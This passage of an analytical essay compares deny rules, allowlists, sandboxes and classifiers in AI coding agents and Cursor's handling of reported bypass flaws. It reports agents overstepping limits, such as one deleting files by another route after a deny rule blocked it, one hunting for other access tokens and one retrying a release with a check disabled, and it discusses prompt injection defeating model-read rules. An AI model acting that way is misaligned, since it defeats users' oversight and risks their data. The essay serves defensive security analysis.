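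Official records from GCVE (2025), MITRE (2026) and NVD's *CVE-2026-31854 Detail* (2026) describe further allowlist flaws, published between November 2025 and March 2026. According to HiddenLayer's *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025), the firm contacted Cursor about the first of these on 29 July 2025 and received confirmation of a fix on 5 November, 99 days later. Cursor thanked HiddenLayer for reporting the "vulnerability" and for helping with the fix, but added that the allowlist was "best-effort, not a security boundary" and recommended the sandbox.

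### Ways to reconcile the two

Cursor may have regarded the allowlist as a security control in July 2025, repaired it, and then promised less after more flaws were reported. The dates are consistent with this, since the earliest known version of the disclaimer is from October. But Cursor kept fixing allowlist flaws after that and published advisories for two of them in 2026, so its conduct did not change with the wording.

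Cursor may also distinguish between errors in the check and limits of its design. If the editor runs a command that matches no allowlist entry, that is an error a programmer can fix. If a permitted program does more than the user expected, the check has still worked as designed. Microsoft makes this distinction for application control, and it would help to explain why Cursor repaired the allowlist but withdrew the denylist, whose gaps no correction could close. But Cursor has not made this distinction publicly, and when HiddenLayer reported an error in the check itself, Cursor answered with the same disclaimer.

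The simplest explanation, which fits both the wording and the advisories, is that "best-effort" describes how much Cursor is willing to guarantee. Cursor repairs the failures people report, but does not promise that the list will hold until the next report or that a repair will come quickly. The test therefore has a mixed result. Cursor has several times treated an allowlist failure as a vulnerability, as a vendor would for a security boundary, but it has not committed to doing so again. The lack of a commitment matters more than the past repairs to someone deciding whether to rely on the list, because those repairs do not bind the company.

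Two disputes from 2026 over other Cursor features show that the parts of the test do not always go together. In one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*, the firm Manifold Security reported a flaw in Cursor's command-line agent on 20 July. Cursor fixed the main problem three days later but did not recognise it as a vulnerability. It then closed the report as "informative", a label for reports with no security impact, and published no advisory. Manifold objected that an advisory is how people still running the affected versions learn of the flaw.

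In the other case, researchers at Mindgard accused Cursor of leaving a flaw open for seven months, as The Stack's *Cursor says seven-month unresolved bug is not its responsibility* reported in July. Cursor replied in *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* that customers decide which projects, prompts and tools to bring into their environment, so flaws that depend on malicious material already being there generally fall outside its bug bounty programme, which pays researchers for reports. Cursor apologised for not answering the researcher promptly, and in August it changed the editor so that the attack no longer worked.

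That position is in tension with CVE-2025-54131, which also depends on malicious material in the agent's context. A bounty's scope determines only whom a company pays, so Cursor could still fix such a flaw and publish an advisory. But a researcher who found the same allowlist flaw today would have less reason to expect a fix or an advisory.

### No identifier for the denylist

The denylist flaw seems never to have received an identifier. Naamneh and Gold mention none, and The Hacker News (2025) gave none when it described the flaw as another issue that version 1.3 addressed. The flaw is easy to confuse with CVE-2025-54131 because both involve auto-run and were addressed in the same release, but the official description of that CVE covers only the allowlist.

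Cursor may have seen no need for a CVE number, since it was removing the denylist and had at first blamed the user's list. However, people on older versions still had the denylist after July 2025. A company that checked its software against the CVE catalogue would have found the allowlist flaw and might have concluded that developers with a denylist were safe. Installing version 1.3 to fix the allowlist flaw would have dealt with both problems, but only companies that thought the flaw applied to them would have had that reason to install it. A CVE number did not require Cursor's agreement. HiddenLayer is authorised to issue CVE numbers and assigned one to its own finding, and Backslash could presumably have asked an authorised body for one.

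By the test, then, Cursor did not treat the denylist as a boundary, even though its changelog called the removal a security improvement.

### Can a failed protection be worse than none?

Naamneh and Gold complain that when products promise security and then fail, users have trusted the protection, become less careful and not looked for any other. This is an argument against a reply a vendor might make, that a guardrail is still better than nothing so long as nobody mistakes it for a boundary.

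The conclusion needs another premise, which Naamneh and Gold leave unstated. Whatever users gave up must have been worth more than whatever the protection still does. Suppose that without a list, a user's own precautions would prevent a share *q* of the harm, and that once the user trusts the list this falls to *r*. The precautions might include reading prompts, keeping backups and storing passwords elsewhere. If the list itself prevents a share *s*, and the two work independently, the user is worse off with the list when

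(1 − *s*) × (1 − *r*) > 1 − *q*.

Against an attacker who can always reword a command, *s* is zero, and relaxing any precaution leaves the user worse off. With plain mistakes, if the list prevents half the harm and the user's precautions would also have prevented half, the user could drop every precaution and be no worse off than before. Backslash's argument is therefore much stronger for attacks than for mistakes, provided its premises about users are true.

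Users trusted the denylist to some extent. Under "expected behavior" in the bug report, tumeden wrote only that the list should not be bypassed, though the command in question was a nuisance rather than a danger. Other forum users were more sceptical; for example, one repeated the prohibitions in the agent's written rules.

Auto-run was meant to let people stop watching, so the premise that users relax is almost true by design. It is uncertain whether they would have kept watching if Cursor had not offered a denylist. The list did not make auto-run less safe for someone like huangyingw, who had already asked to skip all approvals. It did more harm to anyone who had approved each command by hand until the list made auto-run look safe.

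Even for that person, the loss may be small. In the earlier example of 200 commands, replacing the prompts with a denylist that an attacker fully evades lets through only about 0.5 more harmful commands per session, assuming the average refusal rate in Anthropic's test. The argument is strong only if users have also relaxed other precautions, for instance by leaving passwords where the agent can reach them.

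There seems to be no published study of how a command denylist changes what its users do. Cursor could probably learn from its own records how many people switched from approving every command to auto-run after filling in a denylist, and which setting they chose when version 1.3 removed the denylist. People who went back to approving commands had probably been relying on the list, while those who chose Run Everything may have cared mainly about avoiding prompts.

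An experiment would be better evidence. Researchers could randomly assign developers to work with no list, a list described as protection, or the same list with a plain warning. They could record how closely the developers watched the agent, whether they noticed a harmful command the list had missed, and whether they had backed up their work. Anthropic's test recorded only whether people refused a dangerous command when asked.

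The forum evidence on other protections is mixed. Some users had a virtual machine or version control to fall back on. The user who lost nearly everything on their computer had turned on none of the companion settings, but their denylist had only one entry, so confidence in the list was hardly the reason.

### What a disclaimer can do

Users who believe a vendor's plain warning that a list can fail have no reason to trust the list too much. Cursor cannot easily use this defense for the denylist, because its documentation of the lists included no such warning. The known disclaimers came after the denylist was removed and concern other checks.

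Cursor has a better case for the allowlist, because its warning is clear. But the warning is on the security page, and developers can turn on auto-run in the settings without opening that page. The wording in the settings misled at least one user, in February 2026, about what the allowlist still did. Backslash Security, which by September 2025 rated the allowlist "Not Safe Enough", also warned that developers could choose dangerous settings by mistake in the editor's interface. When the settings and the documentation disagree, the settings probably have more influence, since people read them while making the choice.

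The security page is still useful to staff who assess software for a whole company, and The Stack reports that Cursor has more than 50,000 enterprise customers. But in September 2026 the page's caveat about best-effort guardrails came right after an outdated statement that approval was the default, so these readers could think the caveat applied only to people who had changed a setting.

The name Yolo Mode may have been Cursor's best-placed warning, because everyone who opened the settings could see from it that they were taking a chance. "Auto-run" describes the setting more accurately but gives no hint of risk. A sentence next to the allowlist, stating that an attacker may get past it, would restore the warning for the people who need it. It would not explain what else they could do, and users who have already chosen speed over prompts might ignore it.

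## What deny rules are still good for

Although Cursor removed the denylist from its editor, deny rules remain common in coding agents. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and GitHub all offer them in some form, as does Cursor in its command-line agent. According to Cursor's *Permissions*, a deny rule there matches the first word of a command, optionally with its arguments, and takes precedence over any allow rule. The usefulness of a deny rule depends largely on what happens to the commands it doesn't match.

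### A deny rule as an exception

Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line coding agent, asks before it runs commands that could change the system. An example in GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use* allows every git command but denies "git push", which sends the user's work to a shared server. With these two rules, the user doesn't need a separate entry for each git command the agent might need.

Suppose 60 of the 200 commands in the earlier example start with git, and 2 of those are pushes the user wants to review before they run. Taking git off the allowlist adds 60 prompts, while allowing git with a rule that asks about pushes adds 2.

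Using deny rules as exceptions to an allowlist is also less risky than using Cursor's old denylist. With a denylist alone, every unwanted command that the deny rules miss will run. With an allowlist as well, an unwanted command runs only if the deny rules miss it and the allow rules permit it. This never lets more unwanted commands run, and it usually lets far fewer run. In GitHub's example, a push that the deny rule misses will run if it still matches the general git entry, but a push through some other program triggers a prompt.

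This advantage disappears if *A* covers everything. GitHub Copilot's deny rules apply even when the user has allowed all tools, but the result is Cursor's old arrangement, except that Copilot refuses the listed commands instead of asking about them. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* describes a similar setup for Claude Code, in which the user allows all shell commands and adds a script that rejects a few of them. A deny rule that is a small exception in one configuration can therefore become the only limit when the user changes some other setting.

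### What Cursor kept

The simplest deny rule left in Cursor's editor is the protection against file deletion. Cursor lists it with similar protections for browser tools and for files outside the project, all of which can require approval "even when a mode would otherwise run automatically". The user turns on one switch, and Cursor has to work out which calls delete files. Its documentation mentions the usual deletion command but not how many others the protection covers, and Chen and Lin's average denylist was missing 54. Cursor also writes that Run Everything runs every call "without checks", so it is unclear whether the protection works in that mode.

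The other kind of deny rule that is still useful is the block instruction, a plain-English sentence that steers Auto-review's classifier. Users can write block instructions in a settings file or ask the agent to do it. One of Cursor's examples is "Every AWS CLI command should go through approval first", where AWS CLI is the program that controls Amazon's cloud services. The file can apply to all of a user's projects or to one project, and Cursor combines the two if both exist. But if a company defines its own Auto-review instructions centrally, Cursor ignores both files, including any block instructions in them.

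Cursor tells users in its *permissions.json reference* to treat the instructions as "steering, not enforcement". Someone who wrote an instruction requiring approval for every AWS command may never get a prompt, because the classifier allowed the command or the agent, once blocked, found another way.

The instructions also affect only the calls that the allowlist and the sandbox leave to the classifier. One sample instruction in the reference tells the classifier to reject delete operations so that the user can review them. But under the documented order of checks, a command that deletes files inside the project can run in the sandbox without reaching the classifier, so the user would need the separate deletion protection for such commands.

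For the same reason, GitHub's two-rule example has no exact equivalent in Cursor's editor. If git is on the allowlist, a push runs before the classifier can apply an instruction against it. A user tried to solve this by allowlisting only two harmless git commands in the settings file and leaving the rest to the classifier. The user reported in the August 2026 forum thread *Bug* that these entries switched the editor to Allowlist mode and disabled the block instructions.

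A Cursor representative confirmed this and suggested moving the entries to the editor's own settings. The user objected that the allowlist there accepts only whole programs. The representative agreed, called the gap "missing functionality, not just a docs issue", and had no date for a fix. Users who can program could write a hook instead, but that is a lot of work to replace one line in a denylist.

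### Describing an action instead of a string

An instruction written as a sentence can express restrictions that a list of strings cannot. Another of Cursor's examples forbids database migrations, which change a database's structure, on the live database. A developer may run the same migration command on a test copy many times a day, and the difference may be in a settings file, so a rule that matches the command would block both or neither. With a sentence, the user also doesn't need to know every program that could do the same thing.

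In exchange, the user gives up some certainty. A string rule gives the same answer every time it sees the same command, so the user can test it once and expect the result to hold until the software changes. A classifier may allow a command in one session and block it in the next, as Gomes and McPeak saw when they ran the same cases repeatedly. The user also can't tell from the wording of an instruction which commands the classifier will catch. "Anything that touches my SSH config", from another of Cursor's examples, sounds complete, but classifiers miss some dangerous actions even in their makers' own tests.

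Claude Code has both rules that match command text and rules written as prose, and Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* advises users to choose according to how firm the limit has to be. Rules that match command text apply first. A deny rule blocks the command, an ask rule, such as one for pushes, forces a prompt, and the classifier can override neither. The classifier then applies the prose rules. A "soft" rule blocks an action unless the user has clearly asked for it or has written an exception, while a "hard" rule blocks it whatever the user has said.

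A general request does not override a soft rule. In Anthropic's example, asking Claude to "clean up the repo" does not authorise overwriting the project's shared history, but a request that names that action does. Anthropic calls hard rules unconditional, but they apply only if the classifier recognises that an action falls under them. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends a text rule, which takes effect before the classifier.

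Users can also state a limit in conversation, for example by telling the agent not to push until they have reviewed the work. This is perhaps the most natural way to set a limit, but also the least durable. The classifier will respect the limit, but it may be lost if Claude Code drops the message when condensing a long conversation.

Anthropic and Cursor also differ on where to read such instructions from. Claude Code's classifier ignores prose rules in a project's settings files, because a downloaded project could use them to add its own permissions. Cursor reads both its block and its allow instructions from the project folder, so a team can share them, but a stranger's project can also supply them. Cursor says that a call matching an allow instruction still goes through the safety check.

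### Deny rules in three other products

Claude Code, Gemini CLI (Google's command-line agent) and the agent in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, all match rules against command text. They differ in how they resolve conflicts between rules and in how much their vendors promise. The table draws on Anthropic's documentation of permission rules, Google's *Policy engine* and Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, and includes Cursor's block instructions for comparison.

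| Product | How a deny rule matches | Does it override an allow rule? | What the vendor says about its strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Command text, with wildcards; checks each part of a combined command | Yes, always | "isn't a security boundary around the program"; use the sandbox for limits that should not depend on text |
| Gemini CLI | Start of the command, or a text pattern | Only if it has the higher priority | No stated guarantee |
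| VS Code agent | Each part of a combined command, or a text pattern; a match requires approval but does not block | Yes, but some commands run before the editor reads the rules | "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary" |
| Cursor's editor | Classifier interprets a sentence | No; allowlisted and sandboxed commands run first | "steering, not enforcement" |

Google's silence is not reassuring, because matching the start of a command leaves the same gap as in the other products. Google's *Shell tool (`run_shell_command`)* describes the checks behind an older pair of lists as "designed to be secure and flexible", but Google has deprecated the list that blocks commands and directs users to the policy engine instead.

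In Gemini CLI, every rule has a priority from 0 to 999, which the program divides by 1,000 and adds to a base number. The base is 1 for Google's built-in rules, 4 for the user's and 5 for an administrator's. The rule with the higher score wins, so a user's allow rule with priority 100 (4.100) overrides the same user's deny rule with priority 50 (4.050). Someone used to Claude Code, where a deny rule always wins, could easily get this wrong. Any rule the user writes outranks any built-in one. By this arithmetic, a user's deny rule still applies in Gemini CLI's "yolo" mode, where a built-in rule allows every tool. It would then be the main limit left, much like Cursor's denylist in 2025.

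VS Code's version looks most like the old Cursor denylist, because a match prompts the user, who can still approve the command. But the surrounding scheme is stricter, since in the default mode the agent asks about any command that isn't already approved. Microsoft also supplies built-in rules that require approval for risky commands such as deletion.

Microsoft warns that the software may approve a read-only or sandboxed command before it evaluates these rules, so the user sees no prompt even for a command they have listed. Cursor users saw the same behaviour when the sandbox replaced the allowlist prompts. Anthropic's Claude Code, by contrast, still obeys explicit deny rules when the sandbox is on, although by default it runs other sandboxed commands without a prompt, even if the user has asked for one before every command. A user who doesn't want the agent to commit code could forbid the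 commit command in Claude Code and keep the sandbox. In Cursor's editor, a block instruction would not stop a commit that worked in the sandbox.

### An ordinary action the user does not want

The users who asked for deny rules had a reasonable case, and the documentation of rival products suggests that those vendors agree. *Is Cursor Agent denylist not on settings UI now?* describes in two lines which kinds of command should always require approval and which should simply run. People usually know the few actions they dread, but not which of several hundred harmless commands the agent will need next week, so with an allowlist they find out through prompts.

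tumeden's complaint about the unwanted server is a good test, because the agent had no reason to disguise the command. Anthropic writes that a deny rule "covers the invocation Claude usually produces", which is all this user needed. The rule will sometimes fail, for instance when a project script starts the server as one of its steps, but then the user has to stop a stray server, which is only a nuisance.

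This case needs a predictable rule and a visible sign when the rule has stopped something, but no further limit for safety. A text rule is better here than a sentence for a classifier because the user wants the same response each time. Cursor's current editor serves tumeden rather badly because Auto-review will start the server without consulting the classifier if the server can run inside the sandbox. The alternatives are a hook or an allowlist with sandboxing off, which brings back the prompts.

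The same kind of slip can do much more damage if the command deletes files. A deny rule will still catch the usual form of the command, and it is worth having for that alone. But the user should assume it will miss some deletions and keep the project under version control, with a copy somewhere the agent can't reach.

### An agent that looks for another way

In the forum thread about the refused deletion, the deny rule blocked the agent's first attempt but not the alternative it tried next. The refusal indicated that one command was unavailable, but not that the user did not want the files deleted.

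In *How to set cursor CLI permissions on Linux?*, a Cursor representative reminded a user having trouble with deny rules that the command-line agent, too, "might try different methods if one tool is blocked". Anthropic gives two examples of this, adapted from its own incident log. In one, the agent failed to log in to a service and began searching the computer for other access tokens. In the other, a check stopped a software release, and the agent tried again with the check turned off.

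Giving the agent a reason for the refusal may help. In Gemini CLI, the writer of a deny rule can attach a message, such as "Deletion is permanent", which goes to both the model and the user. In Claude Code, a user who refuses a prompt can add a comment, which the agent receives before continuing. If the user refuses without a comment, Claude Code normally stops the agent's turn, so the agent cannot immediately look for a substitute. A deny rule that blocks a command while the user is away does not stop the turn this way. Anthropic's classifier returns each refusal with an instruction to look for a safer path and not to get around the block, but this works only if the agent cooperates.

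Anthropic also sets a limit that doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. After 3 refusals in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and turns to the user, or ends the session if no user is present. This stops an agent that keeps failing, but not one whose second attempt succeeds, as in the forum case.

A classifier's error rate on single actions can understate the risk when an agent keeps trying. Suppose an agent tries up to three routes to an unwanted result, and the classifier misses each with the 17% probability that Anthropic measured for overeager actions. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one getting through would be 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. The real figure is probably lower, because a classifier that catches the first attempt will often catch a similar second one.

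A rule that describes the result works better here than one that names a command, provided every attempt reaches the classifier. In Cursor, some attempts may not, because the agent's substitute could be on the allowlist, work in the sandbox, or be an edit made with the editor's own tools. The user therefore also needs a narrow allowlist, so that unfamiliar methods lead to the classifier or a prompt. For actions on other machines, the firmest limit is one set on the other machine. If the agent's account has no right to delete a database, the agent can't delete it with that account, whichever command it chooses.

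### An agent following an attacker's instructions

A deny rule's one useful property against prompt injection is that the program applies it, so an attacker who has taken control of the model cannot persuade the model to ignore it. Anthropic says its permission rules "are enforced by Claude Code, not by the model". Some Cursor users repeated their prohibitions in the agent's written rules, but the model treats those as more text to weigh, so an attacker could persuade it to ignore them.

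A deny rule may stop a crude injection written for many victims at once, but it can't be relied on to stop an attacker who anticipates such rules. A block instruction might catch a reworded command, since Cursor's classifier evaluates what the command does. But the classifier may read files that the attacker wrote, and the instruction never applies to allowlisted or sandboxed commands.

Deny rules are more reliable when the thing they block has only one name. A user can deny a whole tool, such as an MCP tool that writes to a database. Claude Code then hides the tool from the model, and Gemini CLI and Copilot CLI have similar options. An attacker can't get around this rule by rewording the call. But if the agent also has a terminal and the database password, it may be able to reach the same database through another program.

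Deny rules about files can also become firm limits when a sandbox enforces them. On their own, Claude Code's deny rules for reading and editing files cover its built-in file tools and the file commands it recognises, but not a program that opens the file itself. When the sandbox is on, Claude Code adds these rules to the sandbox's restrictions, and the operating system applies them to every program that a sandboxed command starts. The same rule, for example one that stops the agent reading the folder where the user keeps their keys, then applies to a sandboxed command however an attacker words it.

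The main protection against prompt injection has to come from a sandbox with narrow access to files and the network, and from keeping passwords and keys out of the agent's reach. Anthropic says the sandbox holds even if an injection gets past the model's judgment, and Microsoft advises anyone concerned about injection to sandbox the agent's commands or run VS Code in a container. Microsoft's sandbox restricts terminal commands but not all other tools, so VS Code users still have to decide which of those tools may run without approval.
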